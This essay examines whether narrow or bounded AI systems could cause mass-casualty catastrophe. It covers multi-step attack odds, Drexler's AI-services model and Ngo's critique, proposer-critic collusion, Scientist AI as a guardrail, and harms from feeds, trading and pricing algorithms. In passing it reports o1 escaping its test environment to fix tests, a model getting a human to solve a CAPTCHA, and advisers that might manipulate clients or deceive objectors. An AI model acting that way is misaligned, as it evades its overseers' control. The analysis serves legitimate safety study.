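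The analogy shows that something very simple can destroy something much more complex. It is weaker as evidence about civilisation, which can invent defences it did not have when the attack began. People can bomb factories, disconnect networks and develop vaccines. A replicator that did not understand these responses would have to win before people made them, or survive them all. Critch and Krueger's definition usefully leaves open whether any narrow system could do that, but for the same reason it is not evidence for either side.

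### A plan fails at its weakest step

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell and colleagues similarly hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of ten mental faculties will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. A complicated attack is a series of tasks. If all of them are necessary, an attacker who fails at one will fail at the whole attack, however skilled it is at the others.

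Suppose a plan has five necessary steps. The attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of them except the third, where the chance is 5%. If the chances are independent, the whole plan succeeds with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.033,

or about 3%. An AI system that raised the third step to 0.9 would raise the whole to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The same help does much less for an attacker who is also weak at the second step.

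| Steps where the attacker has a 5% chance | What the AI system improves | Whole plan before | Whole plan after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | Step 3, from 0.05 to 0.9 | 3.3% | 59% |
| Steps 2 and 3 | Step 3, from 0.05 to 0.9 | 0.18% | 3.3% |
| Step 3 | Step 4, from 0.9 to 1 | 3.3% | 3.6% |

The bottom row shows that superhuman skill is not dangerous in itself, since even perfect performance adds almost nothing at a step the attacker could already manage. In the top row, 0.9 need not be superhuman, so merely competent help is enough if the attacker lacked competence at that step.

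Help with step 3 can still be dangerous when an attacker has a second weak step, because the protection that step gives depends on how many people try. Improving step 3 makes success 18 times as likely whether there are one or two weak steps. For one attacker making one attempt, that is a gain of 56 percentage points with one weak step and only 3 with two. But if a thousand attackers each had two weak steps, the expected number of successes would rise from about 2 to about 33.

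These calculations assume one attempt per step, but an attacker who can retry in private needs only about 45 attempts at a step with a 5% chance of success to have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. They also assume a fixed plan, but an unusually capable system might find a route that avoids the difficult step. A route with four steps, each with a 90% chance of success, would succeed about 66% of the time. The calculations also don't estimate how many people a successful attack would kill.

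Toner's reasons for expecting AI to stay uneven suggest which steps are likely to remain weak. Training works very well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and less well where the result takes years to appear. AI also has trouble when the information it needs is scattered across old documents and colleagues' memories, when an opponent is trying to make it fail, and when the work is physical. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds his own equipment and has to work out why it does not quite fit. She finds it hard to imagine an AI system without hands-on experience advising him as well as a scientist who has spent 40 or 50 years in laboratories. She thinks all of these abilities are possible for AI but may come much later than others.

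A plan for mass killing would probably run into several of these difficulties. The attacker can't rehearse the final attack, the police would try to stop it, and someone may have to make and move something physical. Breaking into computers would run into fewer, because the work is digital and an attacker can often tell immediately whether an attempt has worked.

### Who can do the steps that the system can't?

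The simplest way for such a system to be catastrophic is for its user to make up for its weaknesses. Toner thinks "centaurs", her word for people and AI systems working together, may remain important for a long time because people can compensate for what AI does badly. She has ordinary work in mind, but a criminal can compensate in the same way. How much this matters depends heavily on the criminal's own skills. A trained scientist who lacks one technique is in the top row of the table. A novice might be weak at four steps out of five, and a tool that fixed only one of them would leave the novice's chances of success very low.

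Other software can also fill gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a system's strengths to cover for its weaknesses. For example, developers let a model read an enormous amount of text at once because it lacks long-term memory, or connect it to a search engine because its recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the result brittle, and they think rereading everything each time will not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. This is a fair objection to calling the system general, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker may need the workaround to succeed only once.

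Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system because a model with tools can perform differently from the model alone. They admit this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Someone who tests the model alone may find a weakness that its users don't face.

Finally, a system can pay or persuade people to do what it cannot. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay, uses this possibility to argue that strategic skill is what matters for existential risk from AI agents. It describes a "strategically superhuman" agent as one that is better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Such an agent can predict people and institutions, persuade people, build coalitions, and gather resources over years while adjusting its plans. It does not need to be able to physically solve a Rubik's Cube,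 because it can pay or persuade someone who can. On this view, the world could face an existential risk before anyone built AGI, but not before someone built an agent at least as good as humans at strategy.

A commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* objected that a clever agent running on a laptop with little money would not achieve much, and expected its human opponents to have AI help too. The author replied that strategic ability depends on circumstances, so an agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. This defends the claim but makes it less informative, because it is not very surprising that an agent defined as having those resources can buy what it lacks.

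Money is also a limited substitute for skill. A strategist who wants to hire accomplices for mass murder has to find people who share the aim or hide it from them, and any of them might go to the police. Splitting the work into innocent-looking jobs reduces that risk, but somebody still has to put the pieces together. Persuasion may go further. Critch and Krueger give the Holocaust as an example of a catastrophe that one man's words did much to bring about. Hitler did not need to know how to run a railway, since others did that for him. But he also had a party and then a state, which took him years to get.

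If strategic skill is what's scarce, the dangerous AI system would be able to plan and would understand people and institutions broadly, though it might be hopeless at chemistry, code and Rubik's Cubes. That makes it less narrow than a protein-structure predictor and close to Carlsmith's strategically aware agent. A human strategist can use a far narrower system, because it has to supply only the technical skill that the strategist can't find elsewhere. So a system that is weak at most things could be dangerous in two very different ways, either as a planner that relies on people to carry out its plans or as a specialist tool for a human planner.

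### When one superhuman skill changes the outcome

A narrow AI system can help a human planner cause a catastrophe only if it removes an obstacle that was actually stopping people and the planner can get past the others. Superhuman skill matters most for steps that no person could do, or do fast enough. If human experts can already do a step, the system mainly gives that skill to people who could not have hired an expert, which it can do without being better than the experts.

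The level of skill that counts as dangerous also depends on defences. In Sotala's example of biological warfare, an attacker needs more skill when the world is better at biological defence. A system could therefore become more dangerous without improving if public-health agencies lost funding, or less dangerous if they gained it. Sotala also notes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear power's arsenal. In that case the danger comes from control of the arsenal, and a mediocre system in the same position could be more dangerous than a brilliant one without access to anything important.

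To reach ten million deaths, the harm must also grow without skilled work at every stage. A pathogen or a computer worm makes its own copies, but a chemist with superhuman skill at designing poisons still has to produce and deliver enough poison for ten million people, and the design does little to help with that.

A single skill is least likely to be enough when the attacker wants permanent control, because the people who resist can choose the countermeasures the attacker handles worst.

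## Would a set of narrow AI services avoid the danger?

A group of specialised AI systems working together could have skills that none of them has alone. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could become superhuman at almost everything this way without anyone building a superhuman agent. He expects progress to come from an industry that keeps producing better tools, rather than from the single self-improving machine that others imagine. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, sees a clear parallel with Drexler's better-known work on nanotechnology, which he promoted as a precise kind of manufacturing and not as machines that copy themselves.

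A service is a task that an AI system does for a person or another program, such as translating a page or planning a car's route. Drexler expected developers to automate more and more tasks, including the development of new services. If someone wanted a service that did not exist, other services could help build it. The collection would then have general ability even if no system in it could do everything. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, Drexler (2019) says that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) plays the role that "general" plays in AGI.

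This world would still have agents, including self-driving cars, but they would be one kind of product among many. Drexler said that no one needs a general agent to improve AI or to get useful work out of it.

Drexler's services perform narrow tasks, but they can know a great deal. A perfect translator would need to understand history, chemistry, sport and human motives, even though it would only turn one text into another. "Bounded" describes these systems better than "narrow". Some of them would have the broad model of the world that Carlsmith's strategic awareness requires, so their safety has to come from the limits on their tasks.

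### One job, divided up

Drexler tests his idea on engineering design because the work seems to require a dangerous agent. A good design system has to talk with people, model the outside world and make plans, and Bostrom had warned that a system with those abilities might recruit people as unwitting tools.

Suppose a city wants a railway bridge. In Drexler's scheme the work would go roughly like this:

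1. One service talks with the city's engineers, looks at their sketches and produces an informal description of what they want.
2. A second service turns the description into technical requirements, such as load, span and cost, and helps the engineers to revise them.
3. Other services propose bridges, simulate them and score them against the requirements, including ones so obvious that nobody mentioned them. They repeat this until they have good candidates.
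4. A shared library stores the useful parts of new designs for later projects.
5. Further services screen the candidates and compare them with competing designs. The city decides what to build, and experience with the finished bridge informs later designs.

Separate services develop and upgrade all of these. Drexler expects real systems to divide the work more finely, since designing a computer chip has little in common with designing an aircraft frame.

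Human engineers already organise design in much this way. A general agent would have to do the same tasks internally, so combining them in one system would hide the complexity without removing it. Separating the tasks makes them easier to inspect. The city can read the requirements before design work starts, and its engineers can test the simulator on bridges whose behaviour they already know.

None of these services has the task of improving itself or making sure that the bridge gets built. Drexler also expects developers to weed out activity that does not help with the task, because somebody has to pay for the computing power it uses. This is a good argument that a bridge designer would not secretly plot to take over the world, but a weaker one against behaviour that raises the designer's score. If the simulator underestimates high winds, the search may favour bridges that score well only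 because of the error, and pressure for efficiency would not stop this.

### Why the whole might not act as one agent

A set of AI services could still be dangerous as a whole even if each service is safe by itself. Some people in AI safety assumed that a system of rational agents would behave like a single rational agent, but Drexler calls the case for this extraordinarily weak.

The assumption draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet certain conditions of consistency, it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility,

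EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where a is an action, each o is a possible outcome and U(o) is how highly the agent values it. This can sound as though every competent system must have ambitions for the world. But a program that acts only once can't be inconsistent, and neither can one that values all outcomes equally, so both satisfy the theorem trivially. The theorem also covers individual agents. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of several, and a group of rational agents need not maximise anything. One service can propose a plan while another looks for faults in it, which is exactly what a customer would want.

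Drexler thinks developers can make it very difficult for the proposer and the critic to collude. They can use many critics with different training and information, give them no memory of earlier cases, and set up the system so that any one of them can expose a bad answer. Having more critics adds little protection unless they differ from one another. Suppose each of ten critics misses a certain kind of deception 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all ten miss it with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten have the same blind spot, the probability is still 20%.

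Drexler also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against the usual conclusion that a superintelligent system would seek power. If the thesis is true, such a system can have the goal of translating one sentence. Acquiring resources or resisting shutdown would not help it finish the translation, and he thinks developers can divide practical work into tasks that, like this one, have an end.

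He concedes that something like Bostrom's intermediate goals would still appear in the system as a whole. Useful software tends to survive, for example, and successful companies acquire resources. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light, and says they don't amount to a will any more than an ecosystem's tendencies do. That seems right, but it only rules out the danger from a system with a will of its own. An economy has no will either, and people can still find it very hard to stop one from doing harm.

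#### Advice and decisions

Yudkowsky worried that a powerful planner's plan can be dangerous whoever carries it out. Drexler answers part of this worry. Suppose an adviser can recommend plan A, which is worth 10 if the client adopts it but has only a 50% chance of being adopted, or plan B, which is worth 6 and has a 90% chance. An adviser that maximises expected value will prefer B (5.4 against 5), but would do even better by misleading the client into adopting A, if it can. Developers could instead score each plan by its value *assuming the client adopts it*. The chance of adoption then doesn't affect the score, which removes the reason to manipulate the client.

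This removes one incentive to deceive, but the plan might still include misleading a regulator or disabling a rival, and the client has to notice. Drexler relies on human review to catch such steps, with help from critics and from models that predict what people would disapprove of. He also admits that developers who compete for customers may end up with systems that give appealing but harmful advice.

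Drexler expects people to keep control of the important decisions. They will let AI systems handle tasks that reward fast reactions, such as missile defence and high-speed trading, but strategy is slower. Even when a response must be fast, people can take their time planning it, as American nuclear planners do when they spend years revising plans that allow for a response within minutes. A system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person several excellent options, and Drexler thinks senior leaders will want to keep their authority.

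Ngo expects the pursuit of efficiency to remove people from decision-making. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's advice has no obvious use, and a company might eventually combine its advisers and managers into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Military rivalry gives countries another reason to remove people, since a country that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Leaders' wish to keep power does give them a reason to resist, but a leader can keep the formal right to decide while approving whatever the machine suggests.

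### The risks that remain

Drexler's report on AI services includes a chapter titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks", and only some of those risks involve an AI agent.

| Risk in Drexler's account | Where the goal comes from | Does it need an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Services help bad actors to do harm | The attacker | No |
| Useful applications disrupt jobs, privacy or military security | Businesses, governments and armies | No |
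| Seductive or addictive applications harm the people who enjoy them | Companies competing for customers | No |
| Services make it easier to build dangerous general agents | The people who build the agent, and then the agent | Yes |
| Interacting services start to behave like an agent | Nobody; it emerges from the interactions | Something close to one |

Limiting a service to one task does little to prevent misuse, because a service that designs molecules can design a poison without leaving its task. Drexler replies that other services could detect attacks and defend against them, but he does not try to show that these defences would succeed. Dividing the work among services might help a little, because an attacker may need several providers, any of which could refuse. It could also make the attack easier, because each provider would see only a piece that looks harmless.

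The fourth risk undermines some of the safety that services were supposed to provide. If services can build anything, they can build a general agent, and Drexler thinks somebody will probably use them to build one unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that capable services will come first and give people time to strengthen their defences, but there won't be much time if someone can turn the services into a general agent almost as soon as they exist.

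### Would the services turn back into an agent?

Ngo argues that Drexler faces a dilemma, because more powerful services are each harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

He gives the critique he was writing as an example of work that is hard to divide. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on background knowledge from many subjects. He doesn't see how one service could understand the idea while another wrote the essay. He accepts that a capable AI system might have modules, but he expects training to find better divisions than people can specify, and people may not understand those divisions. They would then lose the opportunities to inspect the work that made the bridge project reassuring.

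Drexler argued for composing systems from separately trained parts. For example, children rarely chase balls into the road, so a driving system trained only on roads may learn little about that behaviour. A separate model of human behaviour, trained partly on playgrounds, could supply that knowledge. Ngo draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same kind of overlap, arguing that if many services need to understand people, it may be cheaper to build one system that does and use it for everything.

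A harder problem for Drexler is the overseer, which has to choose and combine services for an unfamiliar job. Ngo thinks this would take a broad understanding of the world and the ability to monitor complex plans over long periods. An overseer with a goal of its own could use every other service to pursue it. Developers could divide the overseer into bounded services too, but it is again unclear whether the divided version could compete.

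Even without a sophisticated overseer, connecting a planning service to one that carries out plans might be enough to create the danger, as in Carlsmith's example of the automated chief executive. A plan to cure cancer might still include acquiring laboratories and deceiving anyone who objected. A person could read the plan before the second service started, but an impatient user can remove that pause.

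#### Tools and agents

An earlier version of this argument concerned "tool AI", which gives information and leaves all actions to people. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen claims that agents will outperform tools in intelligence as well as in efficiency and economic value. Tools are at an economic disadvantage because human approval takes time. The claim about intelligence rests on the idea that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". Reinforcement learning trains a system through the rewards its actions bring. Even answering a question involves choices that resemble actions, such as which data to examine and when to stop calculating. A system that learns to make those choices well should give better answers.

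Language models got much of their ability from predicting a fixed collection of text, without acting in the world. This is partial evidence that most of the intelligence in an agent could come from a tool. But the tool may become an agent once a developer connects it to a browser and runs it in a loop.

*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering tools that recommend plans. If someone asks a tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they control, one of those resources is the AI system itself. It may be the most useful one they have, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The tool could recommend this without any desire for power. The user can refuse, but might well agree if they are losing to a competitor.

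### What developers built

Drexler's forecast did badly on the individual systems and better on how they would fit together. He expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single general language model can now provide many of those services. Ngo was closer to the truth about whether broad ability would come in one system.

Drexler acknowledged this in 2023, when he reviewed his forecasts. He wrote that language models significantly weakened, but did not settle, his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. General agents now looked easier to build than he had expected, and he thought people would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive reason to prefer one powerful agent to a well-organised group of systems with limited roles, an arrangement he called an "open agency". He expected the main threat to come from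 people who were irresponsible, malicious or seeking power.

Drexler's description of the structure has held up well. Developers often connect a general model to a search engine, a program that runs code and other models that check its work. They also adapt general models to particular jobs through instructions and further training. Drexler now thinks that generality makes this kind of specialisation easier.

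But the limits in these systems are different from the ones he described in 2019. A stolen general model could fill almost every role in the bridge project, whereas a stolen bridge simulator could only simulate bridges. The instructions that limited the general model to one role may not come with it. A proposer and a critic may also be two copies of one model, and so be likely to share blind spots.

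He was also too doubtful about demand. Companies increasingly sell their models as agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says this is because customers want them. It also argues that training a model to be more effective makes it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers intend this. Its examples are OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that came up with a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. These unexpected steps towards completing a task are some evidence that giving a model a narrow task doesn't reliably limit what it does, but they are far from showing that the models had lasting goals of their own.

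### A general model without goals

If developers keep building general models, another option is to build one without goals. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Scientist AI would have no agency, but it would combine in one system the general abilities that Drexler thought developers could spread across many.

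Scientist AI has two parts. A world model produces theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The aim is to say how likely something is to be true, whereas developers train ordinary chatbots to imitate people and then to please them. In simplified form, the system averages over its theories:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data).

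Suppose an engineer asks an AI system how likely a tank is to burst. One theory has a 70% chance of being right and implies a 10% risk, and the other has a 30% chance and implies a 90% risk. Weighting each theory's estimate by its chance of being right gives 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 34%. Using only the more probable theory would give 10%. Accounting for both theories should make the system less likely to be confidently wrong.

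The system is not supposed to choose an answer for the effect it will have on the engineer. If the training works, the system doesn't meet Carlsmith's test for agentic planning, however much it knows about the world, and it has no reason to hide its abilities or resist being switched off. Bengio and his colleagues want scientists to use it for research and developers to use it as a guardrail. It would estimate the chance that another AI system's proposed action will cause harm, and a developer could block the action if the risk was too high.

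A person can still turn such a model into an agent. They could ask which of ten actions is most likely to make them rich, carry out the best one, report what happened and ask again. A short program could automate these steps. The combined system would then have a goal, and the model's honest answers would make it more effective. Preventing this means controlling who can use the model and what they can connect to it.

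Access matters just as much for misuse that doesn't involve a loop, because a poisoner would want accurate answers, and a Scientist AI would be best at giving those.

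## Have algorithms with simple goals already done large-scale harm?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks social media is already an example of narrow AI doing serious harm. Davis (2021), in *'Yeah, we're spooked'*, reports his view that a machine need not be more intelligent than humans in everything to pose a serious risk. His example is the recommender system, the software that chooses which posts, videos or articles each user sees. Russell argues that even with a goal as simple as getting more clicks, this software can change its users, and through them whole societies, without general intelligence or ill will.

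In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell told senators that these systems have more power over what people take in than any dictator in history. He had gone further in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), listing the resurgence of fascism and possibly the end of NATO among the consequences. The argument's claim about incentives is fairly secure, but its claims about what real feeds have done to people are much harder to establish.

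### How a feed could change its users

In a World Economic Forum podcast interview, Russell explained that the algorithm represents each person only as a click history, such as the last thousand items it showed them and whether they clicked on each one. The algorithm uses a rule, called a policy, to choose the next item based on that history, and training adjusts the policy to get more clicks over the long term.

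Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, put the idea into mathematical form. They describe a user's tastes at time t with a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item the user picks with a similar list, xₜ. Engagement is the product uₜ·xₜ, which is large when the item matches the user's tastes. A short-sighted system chooses whatever should get the most engagement now. A system trained for the long term tries to maximise the expected total,

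E[u₁·x₁ + u₂·x₂ + … + u_T·x_T].

The items a user sees today can affect their tastes tomorrow, so the system can raise total engagement either by finding items that suit the user or by shifting the user's tastes toward ones that yield more engagement. Some tastes yield more because more content is available for them, or because people with strong preferences engage more than people with mild ones.

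Suppose a user clicks on 30% of calm posts and 20% of angry ones, but would click on 50% of angry posts after seeing a hundred of them. Over the first hundred posts, a calm feed gets about 30 clicks and an angry feed gets 20. Over a thousand posts, the calm feed gets 300 and the angry feed gets 20 + 450 = 470, having moved ahead after 150 posts. A system that maximises only the next click would always show this user calm posts, while a system that maximises long-term clicks would show angry ones.

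If angry posts tend to be followed by more clicks later, training will favour a policy that shows them, even if the algorithm has no concept of anger or of people. Russell defines an agent as anything that acts on what it perceives, including a thermostat, but a recommender like this has little agency if the word means planning with a model of the world.

A system with an incentive to change people's tastes may not succeed. Changing tastes is slow, and may gain the system far less than getting better at predicting what people already like. In the example, the system would also have to connect clicks on the five-hundredth post with its choice of the first hundred. Carroll and colleagues found that a long-term policy pushed users towards a single set of tastes, and that a short-sighted policy did the same to a lesser degree. But the users were simulated, and their tastes changed according to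 a model taken from earlier work. The researchers write that nobody has yet measured how much undesirable influence happens in practice.

Russell's account of polarisation needs a further step. He told the Senate that theory and simulations suggest that recommenders make users more predictable, and that "common sense" suggests people with extreme views are more predictable than others. That may be true, but someone who only ever wants the cricket scores is also predictable. The algorithm's objective favours whichever way of making users predictable is easiest, and political extremism is only one possibility.

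Russell gives the companies the benefit of the doubt and regards any polarisation as a by-product. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) distinguishes this from an owner deliberately using the system to change people for money or political advantage. That would be misuse, like other deliberate persuasion with AI, rather than a simple goal going wrong by itself.

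### What feeds select

Ranking posts by engagement seems to favour divisive ones. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

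The tweets the algorithm chose were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than those in the chronological feed, each by 0.24 standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation measures how much the tweets in the chronological feed varied. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD across all tweets and 0.75 SD among political ones. Participants felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection, by 0.17 SD.

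The algorithm only partly gave people what they wanted. Participants liked its choices very slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but they valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18 SD). When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what participants said they wanted to see, hostility fell, mostly because people saw fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on their own side. Re-ranking this way might therefore strengthen people's existing views.

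This is good evidence that optimising for engagement selects for hostility, since comparing the two feeds accounts for whom people had chosen to follow. It is weaker evidence of lasting change in people, because participants reported how they felt after single tweets, and those feelings may have faded.

### Whether feeds change people

Russell told the Senate that company secrecy made large-scale experiments on this impossible. Two days later, *Science* and *Nature* published results from several. Outside researchers had run them with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election.

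Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, randomly assigned some users to a feed that showed the newest posts first and left the rest with the usual algorithm. The study included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months they were not significantly less polarised than the rest in their opinions or in their feelings about the other party.

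Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that the chronological feed on Facebook also cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half, but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. The increase made the algorithm look like a protection against misinformation.

Readers could not have known that Guess and colleagues had compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily changed to make untrustworthy news less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 of these emergency changes during the experiment. In a separate dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% over roughly the same period. They can't say how much of the original result this flaw in the comparison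 explains, partly because the periods do not match exactly and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

Other experiments from the project changed what people saw more directly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the share of content from politically like-minded sources from about 54% to 36% for part of a group of 23,377 users. This had no measurable effect on eight kinds of political attitude over three months, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A separate experiment by a team member, which removed reshared posts, did not reduce polarisation either. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) report that cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effect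 on attitudes, even among the people who had seen the most of them.

One reason may be that politics is a small part of what people see. Nyhan and colleagues found that political content made up only 6.9% of the median user's Facebook feed, and news 6.7%. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, so the typical feed leaned toward those sources but still included substantial content from others.

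Studies of YouTube also cast doubt on the popular idea that its recommendations lead ordinary viewers step by step to extremism. In research cited by Milli and colleagues, people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other websites, which suggests that many were looking for such material.

A more recent experiment did find that ranking affects political feelings. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to re-order the feeds of more than 1,200 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. They moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up for some users and down for others. This shifted users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, which is a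 small change, but the experiment altered only one platform for only ten days.

Together, the experiments count against the strongest version of Russell's claim. He said in the podcast that hundreds of nudges a day, "for days on end", can move people a long way. If feeds worked that quickly, changing them for three months should have had a visible effect in the Meta studies. Feeds may still have changed people over many years, in ways that lasted even after the feed was changed. Removing a suspected cause for three months can't show whether that happened.

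Such experiments also can't detect effects that reach everyone. The users with chronological feeds had friends with algorithmic ones, and had chosen whom to follow partly from what the algorithm had shown them earlier. People who write posts adapt too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* notes that US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Less civil politicians affect both groups in an experiment, as well as people who have never used social media, so comparing the two groups would miss the effect.

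### Facebook in Myanmar

The most serious accusation against a social media feed concerns Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's military began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths was conservative. It called for senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide.

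The mission described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hatred, in a country where most users treated Facebook as the internet. It found the company's response slow and ineffective. Later in 2018, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

These findings are about what people posted and what Facebook failed to remove. The mission did not measure how much Facebook's ranking increased the spread of hateful posts, or how many attacks would have happened without the ranking. It said there needed to be an independent and thorough examination of how far posts had led to real violence, and it regretted that Facebook would not provide data on hate speech in the country. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argues that Facebook's algorithms actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and so contributed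 substantially to the atrocities.

Amnesty's claim is plausible, given what Milli and colleagues found about hostility on Twitter, but nobody has established how much Facebook's algorithm contributed to the atrocity. The military had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived, and soldiers carried out the attacks on orders. It was also the company, not the algorithm, that decided to expand in Myanmar with very few moderators who could read Burmese.

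### Markets and prices

Financial markets offer cleaner examples because they record every trade. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traders were already nervous when one investor started an automated program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion.

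The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume. The selling program then sold faster, even though the extra volume did not come from more real buyers. Each program followed a rule that made sense by itself. A five-second automatic pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and the exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades.

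On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, made more than four million unwanted trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. An engineer had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, new instructions activated old code that the firm no longer used, and that code kept sending orders without checking whether they had already been filled. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven good servers, but this made those servers run the old code too.

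Pricing software causes less dramatic harm, but the harm comes more directly from pursuing a goal. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. Each program learned by trial and error to increase its own profit, and had no way to communicate except through its prices. The researchers measured the result as

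Δ = (π − π_competitive) / (π_monopoly − π_competitive),

where π is the average profit. Ordinary competition gives a score of 0 and a perfect cartel gives 1. The programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one of them to cut its price, the other cut its price as well, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. They had learned to punish price-cutting, although nobody had told them to collude and they had no concept of a cartel.

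Something similar may have happened at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues inferred which stations used it from abrupt changes in how they set prices. In a 2020 working paper, they estimated that adopting the software raised profit margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not rise if only one adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which would fit software that took time to learn. The researchers could not examine the programs, so the evidence that they learned to collude is indirect.

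### Optimisation, bugs and people's choices

These cases support Russell's argument to very different degrees.

| Case | What the software optimised | Main source of the harm | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media feeds | Engagement | Optimisation, together with the choices of users and companies | More hostile content; lasting effects on attitudes uncertain |
| Violence in Myanmar | Engagement | The people who incited and carried it out; ranking may have added to it | Probably over 10,000 deaths, with an unknown contribution from ranking |
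| Flash Crash | A share of trading volume | Fast programs interacting on a large scale | Prices mostly recovered the same day |
| Knight Capital | Nothing relevant | Obsolete code and a faulty installation | Over $460 million, mostly to one firm |
| Petrol prices | Probably profit | Optimisation | Higher margins where competitors all used the software |

Knight Capital's loss is poor evidence for Russell's argument because it came from a software fault that better engineering would have prevented, not from software pursuing a measure too well. Harm from optimisation is more worrying because improving the software can make the harm worse. A pricing program that learns faster will discover collusion sooner, and an engagement algorithm that predicts people more accurately will be better at finding the posts that make them angry.

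People's choices also matter in the cases that support Russell most strongly. *Age of the machines* (Jarvis, 2022) quotes the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen as saying that the company did not set out to favour extreme ideas but "made a whole bunch of individual choices for business reasons". A company picks the measure, sees some of the results and decides whether to keep it, and keeping it after enough complaints is no longer an innocent mistake.

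### From harm to catastrophe

Even if Facebook's ranking had caused all 10,000 deaths in Myanmar's 2017 violence, that would be a thousandth of the ten million deaths that count as a catastrophe. A larger army in a larger country could commit a larger atrocity, but its scale would then depend on the army. None of the other cases came close to mass killing.

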